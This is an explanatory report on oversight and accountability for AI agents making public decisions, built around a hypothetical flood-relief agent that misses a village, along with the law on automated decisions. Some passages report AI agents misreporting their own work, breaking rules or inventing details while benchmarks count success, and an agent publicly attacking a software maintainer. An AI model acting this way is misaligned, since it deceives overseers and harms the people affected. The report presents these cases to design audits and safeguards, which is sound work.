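Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. Those trends would reveal a director who had stopped reading, but they could miss agenda control, where the AI shapes which options reach people. Someone who sees only one reasonable option has no reason to override the AI, so Moon and Boudreaux also want evaluations to measure when AI systems control the agenda. Their report presents a mathematical model of group decision-making, so it shows how people could lose control in this way but not how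 often they do.

### What makes a review work

Human reviewers can miss problems when they have too little time. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes a fatal 2018 crash in which a self-driving car alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before hitting a pedestrian, too late for any driver to react. Office reviewers face a milder version of this problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a framework for human oversight, gives a hiring example in which an unsuitable use of AI could go undetected because there are many applicants and little time for each.

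It is less clear how much time is enough. Kahn and colleagues varied the time limit together with how much of the aircraft participants could see, so their results don't isolate the effect of time. An agency can at least keep trivial steps away from the director. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting software check whatever needs no judgement, grouping related actions for review, and requiring separate approval only for consequential ones. The flood agent could check its own dates and map coordinates, leaving the director ten minutes for the choice of forecast and the order of districts.

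**Independent information.** The Dutch experiments give this condition some support, since most participants questioned a supposedly accurate score when they had another source. The director could get the national forecasting centre's bulletin without going through the agent. The director should also see a list of every forecast the agent found, including any it dropped and why. Software outside the agent's control should compile this list from the record of its searches, because an agent can misreport its own work. Mittal and colleagues similarly recommend showing users evidence from the system itself, so that they don't have to rely on the agent's summary.

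The director could also write down a rough ranking before opening the proposal. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people agree more readily with an AI's decision when they see it before making their own. Everyone in the West Point study answered before seeing advice, and most resisted wrong advice. But no group saw the advice first, so the study can't show how much the order helped.

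*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that reviewers must know they may override a system, and that doing so must not hurt their careers when they have speed targets to meet. The European interviews support this, since the professionals interviewed put their company's interests first and wanted clearer rules on overriding. Mitchell and colleagues add that the reviewer should not be someone who benefits from approval, which would rule out a director whose promotion depends on adopting agents quickly. But the American judges show that the authority to override is useful only if reviewers can tell when the system is wrong.

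An agency can plant known errors in an agent's proposals and see whether reviewers find them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. This tests reviewers directly, but a precise estimate takes many trials. If a director catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the director's true detection rate could be from about 46% to 88% (at 95% confidence). The agency would also have to make sure that no planted error could lead to a real payment.

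Seeded errors work best for testing whether a reviewer checks facts. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that judging whether a reviewer was biased requires knowing the right answer, and that developers, users and courts may disagree about the right answer to questions of fairness. The agency therefore can't plant a "wrong" choice between the town and the poorest households the way it can plant a wrong date. It could still test for agenda control by removing a sound forecast from a practice proposal and seeing whether the director asks for it.

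A record of each override, the reason for it and the time spent on review can show when review is weakening. Mitchell and colleagues see a warning sign when reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or when harder proposals take no longer to review than easy ones. A fall in overrides alone is ambiguous, because the agent may have improved. Such logs are also a way of monitoring staff, and setting a target for overrides would distort them. Directors required to override 5% of proposals, for example, could meet the quota by spoiling good ones.

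Reviewers can also use logs to detect selective adherence. If directors raise the town's ranking whenever the agent puts it low, but never do the same for the rural district, the agency can ask why. The log alone can't show whether those overrides were right.

None of these measures keeps the agency's analysts in practice, so Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. Each season, the analysts could rank the districts of one basin themselves before seeing the agent's list. This would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, but it would give the director another independent ranking.

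Green would require an agency to show that its form of review works before it adopts a system, and to submit that evidence for public approval. The flood agency could extend its test on past floods to compare the agent alone, the staff alone, and the agent with the director's review. If the reviewed proposals were no better than the agent's own, the agency could not honestly call the director's signature a safeguard.

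## Who answers when a delegated decision does harm

Suppose the director signs the agent's proposal, the flood comes, and the money reaches every household on the list in time. A village of 240 households gets nothing because the agent took population figures from a seven-year-old map that shows empty land there, and the villagers settled four years ago. At $100 per household, the village missed $24,000. If early money prevents losses worth five times its value, as the agency estimated, the villagers lost $120,000 worth of animals and food that they could have saved.

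When people ask why a relief plan did harm, each party points to another, and all their statements can be true at once. The ministry says that it approved the plan but the aid agency ran the agent. The agency says that its director signed a proposal that gave a source for every figure, but the vendor's agent chose the map. The vendor says that it tells customers in its terms of service to check the data, and that the map came from a reputable publisher. The publisher says that it gives the map away for research, prints the year on it and warns against using it for single villages.

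### What it means to answer for a decision

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body it answers to, such as a minister, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from a fine to a ruined reputation. Publishing information is not enough for accountability, because nobody in particular has to examine it.

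A routing agent can weaken every part of this relationship. The agent chose the map but can't pay a fine or lose a job, while the director, who can, has no good explanation for the choice. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes a similar problem with a poorly trained personnel officer who uses rating software on applicants it doesn't suit. She can state her reasons truthfully, but no reasonable person should accept them, because she doesn't know how the software ranks people or that it fails in such cases.

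The forum may also be the wrong one. Bovens counts at least five kinds (political, legal, administrative, professional and social), each with its own criteria. A donor's auditor may ask whether the money reached the households on the list and find that it did. A court may ask whether the agency followed its rules. The villagers left off the list want to know why, but they have the least power to demand an answer. Loi and Spielkamp add that the public may be entitled to an explanation from the office that used a system but not from the company that built it.

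It is also less clear what conduct the actor has to explain. The director approved a list of payments, but the harm came from the map chosen several steps earlier. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that findings about accountability for chatbots, whose answers an official can check one by one, don't carry over to agents.

### When nobody seems responsible

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that nobody can fairly be blamed for what some machines do. He holds that people are responsible only for what they control. The operator of an ordinary machine answers for its normal use, and the manufacturer answers for defects. But a machine that keeps learning changes its own rules while it works. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, which the manufacturer could not have predicted.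 Matthias thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, so he concludes that society faces a "responsibility gap".

Loi and Spielkamp reply that delegating remains the human's own act, even if its results are hard to control. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, allowing that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without proper warnings. Anyone who knows that population maps go out of date could have predicted that the agent would sometimes use an old one, and could have set a limit on the maps' age, even though nobody at the aid agency could have predicted that it would use this map for this village. The reply therefore closes most of the gap in the flood case, but it doesn't cover a kind of error that nobody had reason to expect.

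*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a split between "fatalists", who think the gap can't be closed, and "deflationists", who expect existing institutions to cope. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) is closer to the deflationist view. It treats AI as part of an institution's structure and keeps the people who work there answerable to elected officials. This approach suits the ministry better than the aid agency, because the villagers did not elect the agency's donors.

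### Many hands

Even if humans made every choice, the villagers might not be able to find the person responsible. Bovens describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people work on a policy that outsiders can't tell who contributed what. Staff often leave before the results appear, so an organisation's conduct can come from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

Agents increase the number of people involved in a decision. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape an agent's behaviour. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) write in *No One to Blame* that agents can also create sub-agents, which lengthens the chain of responsibility faster than anyone can trace it. They drew up 20 diagnostic questions from 15 papers and 27 expert interviews, then applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In one incident, an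 OpenClaw agent with a human-looking identity published a personal attack on a maintainer of a software library after the project rejected its code. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible, but accept that changing the arrangement can make it possible again. An aid agency can choose its arrangement, for instance by refusing to use any agent without a registered operator.

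Bovens describes several ways a forum can deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold each person to account for their own contribution, which is fairest but requires knowing who did what. It can blame the head of the organisation, or every member, though this may punish people who did little wrong. Or it can hold the organisation itself to account. The villagers could then claim from the aid agency without proving who chose the map. But the people who made the mistake might lose nothing, and the payment could come out of next year's relief budget.

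### Blame in the wrong place

The director, who signed the proposal, is the obvious person to end up in what Elish calls the "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where people put the blame when they can't put it on an AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases of accidental harm, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. About 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally bear fault and asked participants to divide the fault among the victim, the AI's user and the company that deployed the AI. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on how the researchers measured the shift.

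That range is too wide to predict how much blame would shift in a real case. The cases also involved private users, not officials. But the result suggests that people could partly blame the villagers themselves, perhaps for not registering with the district.

However, the person nearest the machine is sometimes at fault. A director with ten minutes and no list of alternative maps had little control. But a director who signed without reading, despite having a full day, a warning about the map's age and the power to stop the payment, deserves some of the blame. Calling this director a crumple zone would excuse negligence.

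The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham use the term "agency laundering" for cases where people hand an action to a technology and let it shield them from answering for the result. If the ministry knew that the map omitted new settlements and was glad to have the agent leave them out, it could present a political choice as a technical result. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues describe milder versions, such as disclaimers and terms of service that push responsibility onto users. One expert they interviewed called the general practice "accountability washing".

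An agency can delegate a decision to an AI agent without laundering responsibility if it discloses that it uses the agent, keeps the records and answers for the results. Intent to avoid responsibility is hard to prove, and confusion can protect an agency as effectively as a deliberate plan. One useful test is to ask the agency "Why this map?" and see whether it gives a reason or just names the software.

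### Drift at three interfaces

*New development* (2026), an article on governments' use of AI agents, identifies three relationships in which the results of delegation can differ from what the delegator wanted. Officials delegate to agents, senior officials delegate to junior staff who use agents, and governments delegate AI development to private firms. In each relationship, those doing the work may know more than the delegator and have different goals.

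The old map could get past the analyst, the director and the agency. The analyst trusts the agent to choose suitable data. The director assumes that the analyst checked the choice, although the analyst may only have forwarded the proposal. The agency assumes that the vendor tested the agent in rural areas, but the vendor tested it mostly in towns because they had better records. The error can get through without anyone lying, and better supervision of the analyst would not make the vendor's tests more relevant to rural areas.

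The map's publisher doesn't fit any of these relationships. The agency never delegated anything to the publisher and may not have known that the agent would use the map. An agent that can search for free data can make an agency dependent on organisations with which it has no agreement.

### What the audit trail must contain

To settle any of these disputes, someone has to establish what the agent did. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent system can't be accountable unless it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to answer five questions.

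| The auditor's question | What the log must contain | Example from the flood case |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Each relevant action, with its inputs and outputs | The request for population data, the file that came back and the count for each place |
| In what context? | Retries, blocked attempts, fallbacks, approvals and hand-overs | A newer map failed to load, so the agent used the old one |
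| Did the agent follow the rules? | Every detail that a rule mentions | The year of the map |
| Who was responsible? | The chain from the original request to the tool that acted | The analyst, the agent, its population specialist and the map server |
| Is the record trustworthy? | Protection against later changes | A signed entry that nobody can alter unnoticed |

If a log shows that the agent queried a population database but omits the inputs and outputs, an auditor can't tell whether the agent asked about the village or what answer it received. The context can also change who is to blame. If the agent used an old map because a newer one failed to load, the auditor would want to know who allowed it to continue.

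Suppose the agency had forbidden the agent to use maps more than five years old. According to Nian and colleagues, checking a record against such a rule can show that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the record is not enough to decide. If the log omits the map's year, nobody can decide from it whether the agent complied, however many other events it contains. An agency therefore needs to write its rules before it designs its log.

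The record also has to remain reliable in a dispute, when each party has a reason to change it. In a hash-chained log, every entry includes a short code calculated from the one before, so if someone alters an old entry, the codes no longer match. Digital signatures also let outsiders check the record without trusting the system that produced it.

Checking and recording an agent's actions need not slow it down much. One system that Nian and colleagues describe checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, chained record. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, or about a quarter of a second over thirty calls, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. But the system recorded who carried out each action more reliably than who had originally asked for it, and the ministry, agency and vendor would argue about who had asked.

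An auditor may be able to recover part of a missing record from statistical signals hidden in the text each agent writes. Nian and colleagues report that this method attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent in teams of four to six agents, but only 22% to 24% in a harder test that removed all agent identifiers. The method can't show whether anyone followed a rule, so it is a poor substitute for a proper log.

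No single party should keep the whole record. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft proposal for internet standards, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) would have the user, the agent and each outside service log their own part under a shared identifier. The records would cover conversations and approvals, actions, hand-overs of authority, and changes in what the agent may do. In the flood case, the map server's log would show which file it sent, even if the agent's log differed. They point out that an agent's record of itself may be useful, but can't prove anything to an outsider on its own.

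### Right answers from wrong procedures

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) explain in *Beyond Task Completion* that an ordinary log shows which tools an agent called and with what settings, but not whether the agent reported the data correctly or obeyed the rules. For example, an agent could request a current map, receive a count of 1,200 people for a village and still write "uninhabited" in its proposal. To find this error, an auditor must compare what the agent read with what it wrote.

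Cao and colleagues tested three models on simulated customer service for shops and airlines. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation, such as breaking a company rule, ignoring a customer's wishes or inventing details. The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-5 judged the runs and was also one of the models tested, although the researchers also examined 131 cases by hand.

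*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports violations in 48 of 58 runs (83%) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, earned a perfect score. Some violations were minor, such as writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. Another was doing arithmetic without the required calculator. In one example, the agent added $248 and $259 correctly, but it might have got the next sum wrong.

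*trajectory-judge* (2026), which compares ways of using language models to audit agents, instructs the auditor to count a right answer reached the wrong way as a failure. This requires the agency to decide in advance which procedures are acceptable, because an unexpected procedure may still be valid. Some of the unmatched tool sequences in GeoDisaster, for example, may have been valid.

An audit that checks only results can miss a faulty decision. If the agent used the same old map in a neighbouring basin where nobody has moved for ten years, the payments would be correct and the audit would find nothing wrong. The agent could then use the map again where a new village has appeared. An agency that judged only by outcomes would also punish a sound decision to pay before a flood that never came.

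Auditors can't rely on reading an agent's reasoning, because recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

### Four remedies

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) notes that when a public service fails, people expect it to put things right as well as punish someone. The villagers need an explanation and money, but few remedies provide both.

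**A named official** would at least give the villagers someone to ask. *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), a guide for US state and local agencies, makes "oversight and ownership" one of its four principles. But naming someone can also create a crumple zone, where that person takes the blame for harm they could not prevent. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues use the term "nominal responsibility" for a person who is responsible on paper but has no authority to intervene. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, argue that accountable people need the information, time and authority to challenge results, revise policies or suspend a system. The best candidate is therefore whoever decided to use the agent and could have banned old maps, rather than a director who only has time to sign.

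Step-by-step contracts would help show where a failure occurred. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) traces responsibility through the promises that people, agents and tools make to each other. Each can promise only its own behaviour, and whoever receives a result is responsible for accepting it. For example, if an agent relies on an map and harm follows, the map's publisher has a good defence if it promised a map from a certain year and delivered it. The agent accepted the map, and the agent's owner answers for the agent.

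The vendor can use the same theory because, as Burgess observes, terms and conditions move most of the risk to the user. But the villagers never agreed to any terms. If the contract for the population step had set a five-year limit, the vendor would have broken a promise. Without that limit, everyone may have kept their promises even though the village went unpaid.

Holding the vendor liable could bring the villagers money, depending on how the law divides a loss. Suppose a court assigns 60% of the fault to the aid agency, 30% to the vendor and 10% to the publisher, and the agency can't pay. Under proportionate liability, each party owes only its own share, so the villagers could collect at most $48,000 of their $120,000 loss from the vendor and publisher. Under joint and several liability, they could collect the full amount from the vendor.

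Victims found partly at fault can lose a far larger share of their compensation than their share of the blame. If the court found the villagers 5% at fault, a rule that reduces compensation in proportion would leave them $114,000. Under contributory negligence, a stricter rule, they would get nothing. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. Their mock jurors rarely moved fault across a legal threshold after learning how that would change the payout, which weakens the objection that juries would manipulate their findings. But a vendor that might have to pay for everyone's mistakes could charge relief agencies more or refuse to serve them. A court could also decide that nobody owed the village a payment in the first place.

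**Compensation without proof of fault** avoids that problem. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society already shares the cost through taxes and insurance. The aid agency could set aside 2% of its $2 million, or $40,000, for places its agent wrongly left out. The villagers would only have to show that they lived in the flooded area and met the conditions for a payment. The fund could cover the missing $24,000 within weeks, though not the $120,000 loss.

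The weakness of these payments is that the agency could treat them as a running cost and never fix the map. To prevent this, the agency could require the named official to explain each claim publicly, and use the contracts and the log to recover the money from a vendor that broke its promises. The villagers would be paid before the organisations settled who should bear the cost.

All four remedies depend on the villagers learning that the agent left them out. Before the flood season, the agency could publish the number of people its agent counts in each place, including places where it counts zero. The agency would have to get the place names from local officials, because a list based on the old map would leave the village out again.

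## What the law lets officials hand over

Legislators have written most rules on automated decisions for people who have a file, such as loan applicants and benefit claimants. Villagers who learn that an agent left them out of a relief plan might ask a court or a regulator to step in, but if they never had a file, they have to rely on older, more general law or on the goodwill of the organisation that ran the agent.

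### Decisions about one person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. The right covers decisions that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. It has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises.

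In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice largely closed a loophole that the word "solely" seemed to leave, in which one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. The case concerned a lender that had refused someone a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders decided. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no remedy, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

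The ruling matters for routing agents because they get scores from specialists. If a specialist rates how badly each household needs help, and officials nearly always follow the rating, the rating may count as the decision even though an official approves the payment.

Britain has relaxed its version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may generally let software make significant decisions alone. They must tell the people affected, let them object, and have a human reconsider the result on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so a ministry that used medical files to choose whom to test would have less freedom than one that used age and address.

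The EU's AI Act regulates systems by their intended use. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits and essential services such as health care, prioritizing the dispatch of emergency services, and triaging emergency patients. The list would probably cover an agent that sent rescue boats during a flood, but probably not one that divided cash among districts before it.

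An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the main duties for these uses (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). Legislators wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines first.

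Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases its requirements on four impact levels, which departments determine using the compulsory questionnaire. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) summarises the version amended in April 2023. A person must make the final decision at the two highest levels, and departments must test the data and the model for accuracy and bias before launch at every level. This testing is hard to do for an agent that can find new data while it works, because the agent may fetch a different population map from the one the department tested.

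In the United States, the president's budget office sets the rules for how federal agencies use AI. Under its memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on, for example, civil rights, access to government services, health or public safety. Agencies must test such systems, assess their impact, monitor them and offer an appeal where appropriate, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements. The rule still applies when an official signs the decision, if the system's output is a principal basis for it. The budget office can rewrite the memorandum without Congress's approval, and this one replaced another that was only a year old.

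### Australia after Robodebt

In September 2026 Australia still had no general law on automated government decisions, although the Robodebt Royal Commission had recommended one in July 2023. Parliament has authorised automation one statute at a time. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government*, a consultation paper, counts 46 provisions that authorise it and notes that the Royal Commission strongly criticised this approach.

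The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) explains that a computer system can make decisions under a statute only if the statute expressly allows it. The statute should also name a responsible person by position, usually a minister or the head of an agency, and the law then treats the computer's decisions as that person's own. This gives the public someone to hold to account, but a minister responsible for a million automated decisions can't have examined them.

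Decisions that require judgement get closer scrutiny. The guidance's examples include whether someone has made "reasonable efforts" and whether an action is in the public interest. Parliamentary committees ask whether a system would apply fixed criteria to cases that officials should decide on their merits. A routing agent could partly address that concern by adapting to each case better than a fixed formula. But it may adopt criteria that nobody in authority has approved.

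A 2026 government bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme would have let computers make "evaluative determinations", including exercising a discretion, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that this would automate judgements about people's most basic rights and make the results harder to review. The government changed the bill in July, and again in August after more criticism, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). The Federal Register of Legislation's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) lists the resulting Act as in force. Because of those changes, the Act may not permit everything the government originally proposed.

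Aged care shows the opposite pressure. Since November 2025, a compulsory tool has sorted older people into funding classes, and human assessors couldn't override it. The Senate passed a bill requiring the tool to support assessors' professional judgement rather than replace it, but the lower house had not yet passed it, iTnews reported in July 2026.

The government has asked the Attorney-General to develop a general framework. Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September, described in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The government was unlikely to support it and was still consulting on its own safeguards, according to a news report on her site, *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

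From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they make with, or base substantially on, a computer program that uses personal information. Even a spreadsheet with formulas can count as such a program, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026). But the *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) from the OAIC, the country's privacy regulator, notes that organisations needn't notify the people affected, who get no new right to contest a decision. Western Australia's law, in force since July 2026, requires both notice and a way to ask for human intervention.

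Earlier disclosure rules had little success. In October 2025 the OAIC checked the websites of 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only 17%, about four agencies, disclosed that they automated decisions. For 74%, the OAIC couldn't tell whether they used that authority.

Australia also has federal guidance specifically for AI agents, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, published in June 2026. Its chapter *Whole of AI lifecycle* requires agencies to make a human accountable for an agent's decisions, including those it makes alone over many steps, and suggests ways for people to intervene before irreversible actions. It also recommends an orchestration layer, which is similar to a routing agent. It suggests recording the model's written reasoning to explain decisions, although auditors can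 no longer rely on that reasoning.

### An output that may not be a decision

Unless a statute treats a computer's output as an official's decision, people may be unable to rely on it. An Australian taxpayer named Pintarich found that he could not rely on a computer-generated letter that nobody had checked. In November 2014 he owed A$1,156,788, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. The officer handling the request keyed some details into a template. The resulting letter said the office would accept A$839,115, about A$318,000 less than the debt, and described this as a payout figure that included interest. Pintarich borrowed the money from a bank, which had seen the letter, and paid.

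The tax office later said it had sent the letter in error, and in 2016 it cancelled only part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest and couldn't decide again, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018).

In May 2018 the Federal Court of Australia ruled against him by two judges to one. The majority agreed that the letter, on its natural reading, settled the whole debt. But they held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had made no decision on the interest because he had never considered whether to cancel it, wrongly believing that he lacked the authority. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

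Justice Kerr, who dissented, thought that the legal meaning of "decision" had to keep up with technology. In his view, a court should ask whether the agency was acting within its normal practices and whether people outside it would understand the result as a decision. He also doubted the majority's prediction that such cases would be rare, because officials and automated systems increasingly work together.

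Blycha and colleagues conclude that an output no authorised officer adopted "may not be a decision at all". They have a stake in the problem because they are proposing a legal registry for AI agents, but "may" is a fair reading of the case. The case concerned a human officer and one tax power, not AI agents, and both sides assumed that cancelling the interest required a decision. Parliament can also remove the difficulty by expressly letting computer programs decide, as it did in 2011 for the registration of business names.

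Suppose a flood agent sends 5,000 households a message promising each of them $100, and no official has considered the payments. On the majority's reasoning, the agency could say it had made no decision, even to families who had already borrowed against the promise. A household that the agent refused could also find some routes to court closed, because they are open only to people challenging a decision.

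A director's signature would solve part of this problem, since the director would have reached a conclusion about the districts on the list. But the tax officer had also reached a conclusion about the time to pay, and the majority treated the interest as a separate matter on which he had concluded nothing. By the same logic, a director who approved five districts might have made no decision about a sixth that the agent had dropped. People in that district might then have to argue that the director had a duty to consider them.

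### Decisions that affect everyone at once

Most of the rules for automated decisions wouldn't apply to an agent that ranks districts.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it covers | Would it cover an agent that ranks districts for relief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Solely automated decisions with significant effects on a person | No |
| UK's 2025 Act | In force | The same kind of decision, with fewer restrictions | No |
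| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems | Listed uses, including benefits and emergency dispatch | Probably not, if it only divides cash |
| Canada's directive | In force | Administrative decisions about a client | No, though the government suggests voluntary compliance |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | In force | AI that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, including on health and safety | Probably |
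| Australia's disclosure duty | Starts on 10 December 2026 | Significant decisions about a person that use personal information | No, if it uses only totals for each district |

The same gap affects a vaccination plan. If an agent puts nurses ahead of prisoners, the order may determine who lives, but it is a rule for groups, not a decision about an individual. Article 22 might apply later, when software refuses a prisoner an appointment, but the prisoner's objection is to the plan, which the software has applied correctly.

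Some governments regulate AI use regardless of whom a decision concerns. Blycha and colleagues describe rules from July 2026 that require New South Wales agencies to register every use of AI and refer high-risk uses to a review committee. Singapore's framework for agents includes cases where organisations rank an agent's actions by severity, reversibility and how well people can oversee them, and withhold the highest-ranked actions from the agent. This approach would suit decisions about clearing old forest, but the framework is voluntary.

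For policy-level decisions, older public law matters more. When a legislature gives a power to a particular office-holder, that person can generally pass it on only as far as the law allows. British courts let civil servants act in a minister's name because the minister answers to Parliament for them. Extending that reasoning to software from an outside company would be a large step. In 2004 a US appeals court held that the Federal Communications Commission couldn't hand its decisions to state regulators without permission from Congress, although it could take advice from outsiders if it made the final decision itself. An agency could therefore ask an AI agent for a ranking, but its decisions would be harder to defend legally if it adopted every ranking without reading it.

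The law also requires officials to give reasons for many decisions. EU institutions must give reasons for their legal acts, and US agencies must show how the facts led to their choice, but English law has no general duty to give reasons. Agents could make it easy to comply on paper, since they write fluent explanations on request, but courts don't have to accept those explanations. In 2019 the US Supreme Court blocked a question about citizenship from the census because the government's stated reason was contrived. A court could reject an agent's explanation on similar grounds if the agent wrote it afterwards, without reference to what had determined its ranking, and someone could prove the mismatch.

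Environmental law does the most to open the choice itself to public scrutiny. Under a 2001 EU directive, authorities must assess many plans for farming, forestry and land use before adopting them. They must also describe reasonable alternatives and consult the public. If a ministry used an agent to choose which blocks of old forest to clear, it would have to publish options that the agent might otherwise have left out. But the directive exempts budget plans and plans that serve only civil emergencies, so it would probably not apply to flood relief.

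Courts can also strike down irrational decisions, including some built into software. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled that the government had acted irrationally by refusing to fix an automated benefit calculation. The calculation sometimes counted two monthly salaries in one month, because employers paid early when payday fell on a weekend. Claimants' benefits then swung up and down although their earnings hadn't changed. That year the court also ruled that a Welsh police force had breached its equality duty by not checking whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. That duty applies to policies as well as individual cases, and a public body can't meet it by trusting the vendor.

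Judges are more reluctant to interfere with priorities. A court might object to a map that showed a village as empty land, but it would be unlikely to overrule a considered choice to help the town before the poorest households. Budgets can be even harder to challenge. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1993 that courts couldn't review the Indian Health Service's decision to end a programme for disabled children, because Congress had given the agency a lump sum to allocate as it saw fit.

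### The missing village in Australia

Suppose the flood agency is part of Australia's federal government, and a statute lets its director award relief grants. The AI agent may recommend districts, and the director may approve them after considering the proposal. The agency would need express authority from Parliament to let the agent pay grants without the director. Choosing between districts requires judgement, so under the drafting guidance the agency should first seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department.

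The new privacy rule wouldn't help the 240 households that the agent missed, because the agent had no personal information about them, but they could ask a court to review the decision. The most useful precedent is a 1986 High Court case about a mining company, Peko-Wallsend. A minister had approved a grant of land to Aboriginal owners without knowing that the company had sent newer information about a uranium deposit there. The department had this information on file, but its officials left it out of the minister's briefing. The court set the decision aside, holding that the minister had to consider the most current material available, even if he had not seen it.

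An agent's proposal is much like that briefing. If the agency held a newer map but the agent used the seven-year-old one, the villagers would have a good argument, even if the director didn't know the newer map existed. Their argument would be weaker if a university had the newer map and the agency did not. They would also need the audit trail to find out which maps the agency held.

Winning might not help the villagers much. A court would normally set the decision aside and tell the director to decide again, which could bring the village its $24,000 but not the $120,000 it lost. If the relief scheme had no statute behind it, as with some Australian grants, the main federal law on judicial review wouldn't apply, and the villagers would have to use other, narrower routes to court.

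### The same village and the World Food Programme

If the World Food Programme ran the agent in a country that has joined the UN's 1946 convention on privileges and immunities, the villagers couldn't sue the agency in that country's courts, however old the map was. The convention protects the UN from every form of legal process unless the UN waives its immunity. Governments agreed to this so that no host country could use its courts to control the UN's work, and an aid agency in a country at war has good reason to want that protection.

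The same convention requires the UN to provide another way of settling private-law disputes, but this requirement has given weak protection to people harmed on a large scale. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, thousands of people died and victims sought compensation. The UN rejected their claims in 2013 on the ground that considering them would mean reviewing political and policy matters. In 2016 a US appeals court upheld the UN's immunity even though the UN had offered the victims no other forum. The UN could at least as easily describe a dispute about which districts should get relief first as a policy matter.

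The UN's internal principles for the ethical use of AI, adopted in 2022, are stricter on paper than many national laws. They call for human oversight, transparency and accountability throughout the UN system. As a rule, staff must not leave life-and-death decisions, or others that affect people's fundamental rights, to AI. Unlike Article 22, the principles aren't limited to personal data, so they could cover a ranking of districts, but the villagers can't enforce them in court.

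The villagers' most practical option is the World Food Programme's own complaint system, which includes telephone hotlines and help desks. Staff could check whether the village exists and add it to the next payment, probably much faster than an Australian court would act. The agency's inspector general can investigate fraud and misconduct, which don't include honest mapping mistakes. The villagers could also complain to their government or to donors, who can pressure the agency but usually can't order it to pay a particular village.

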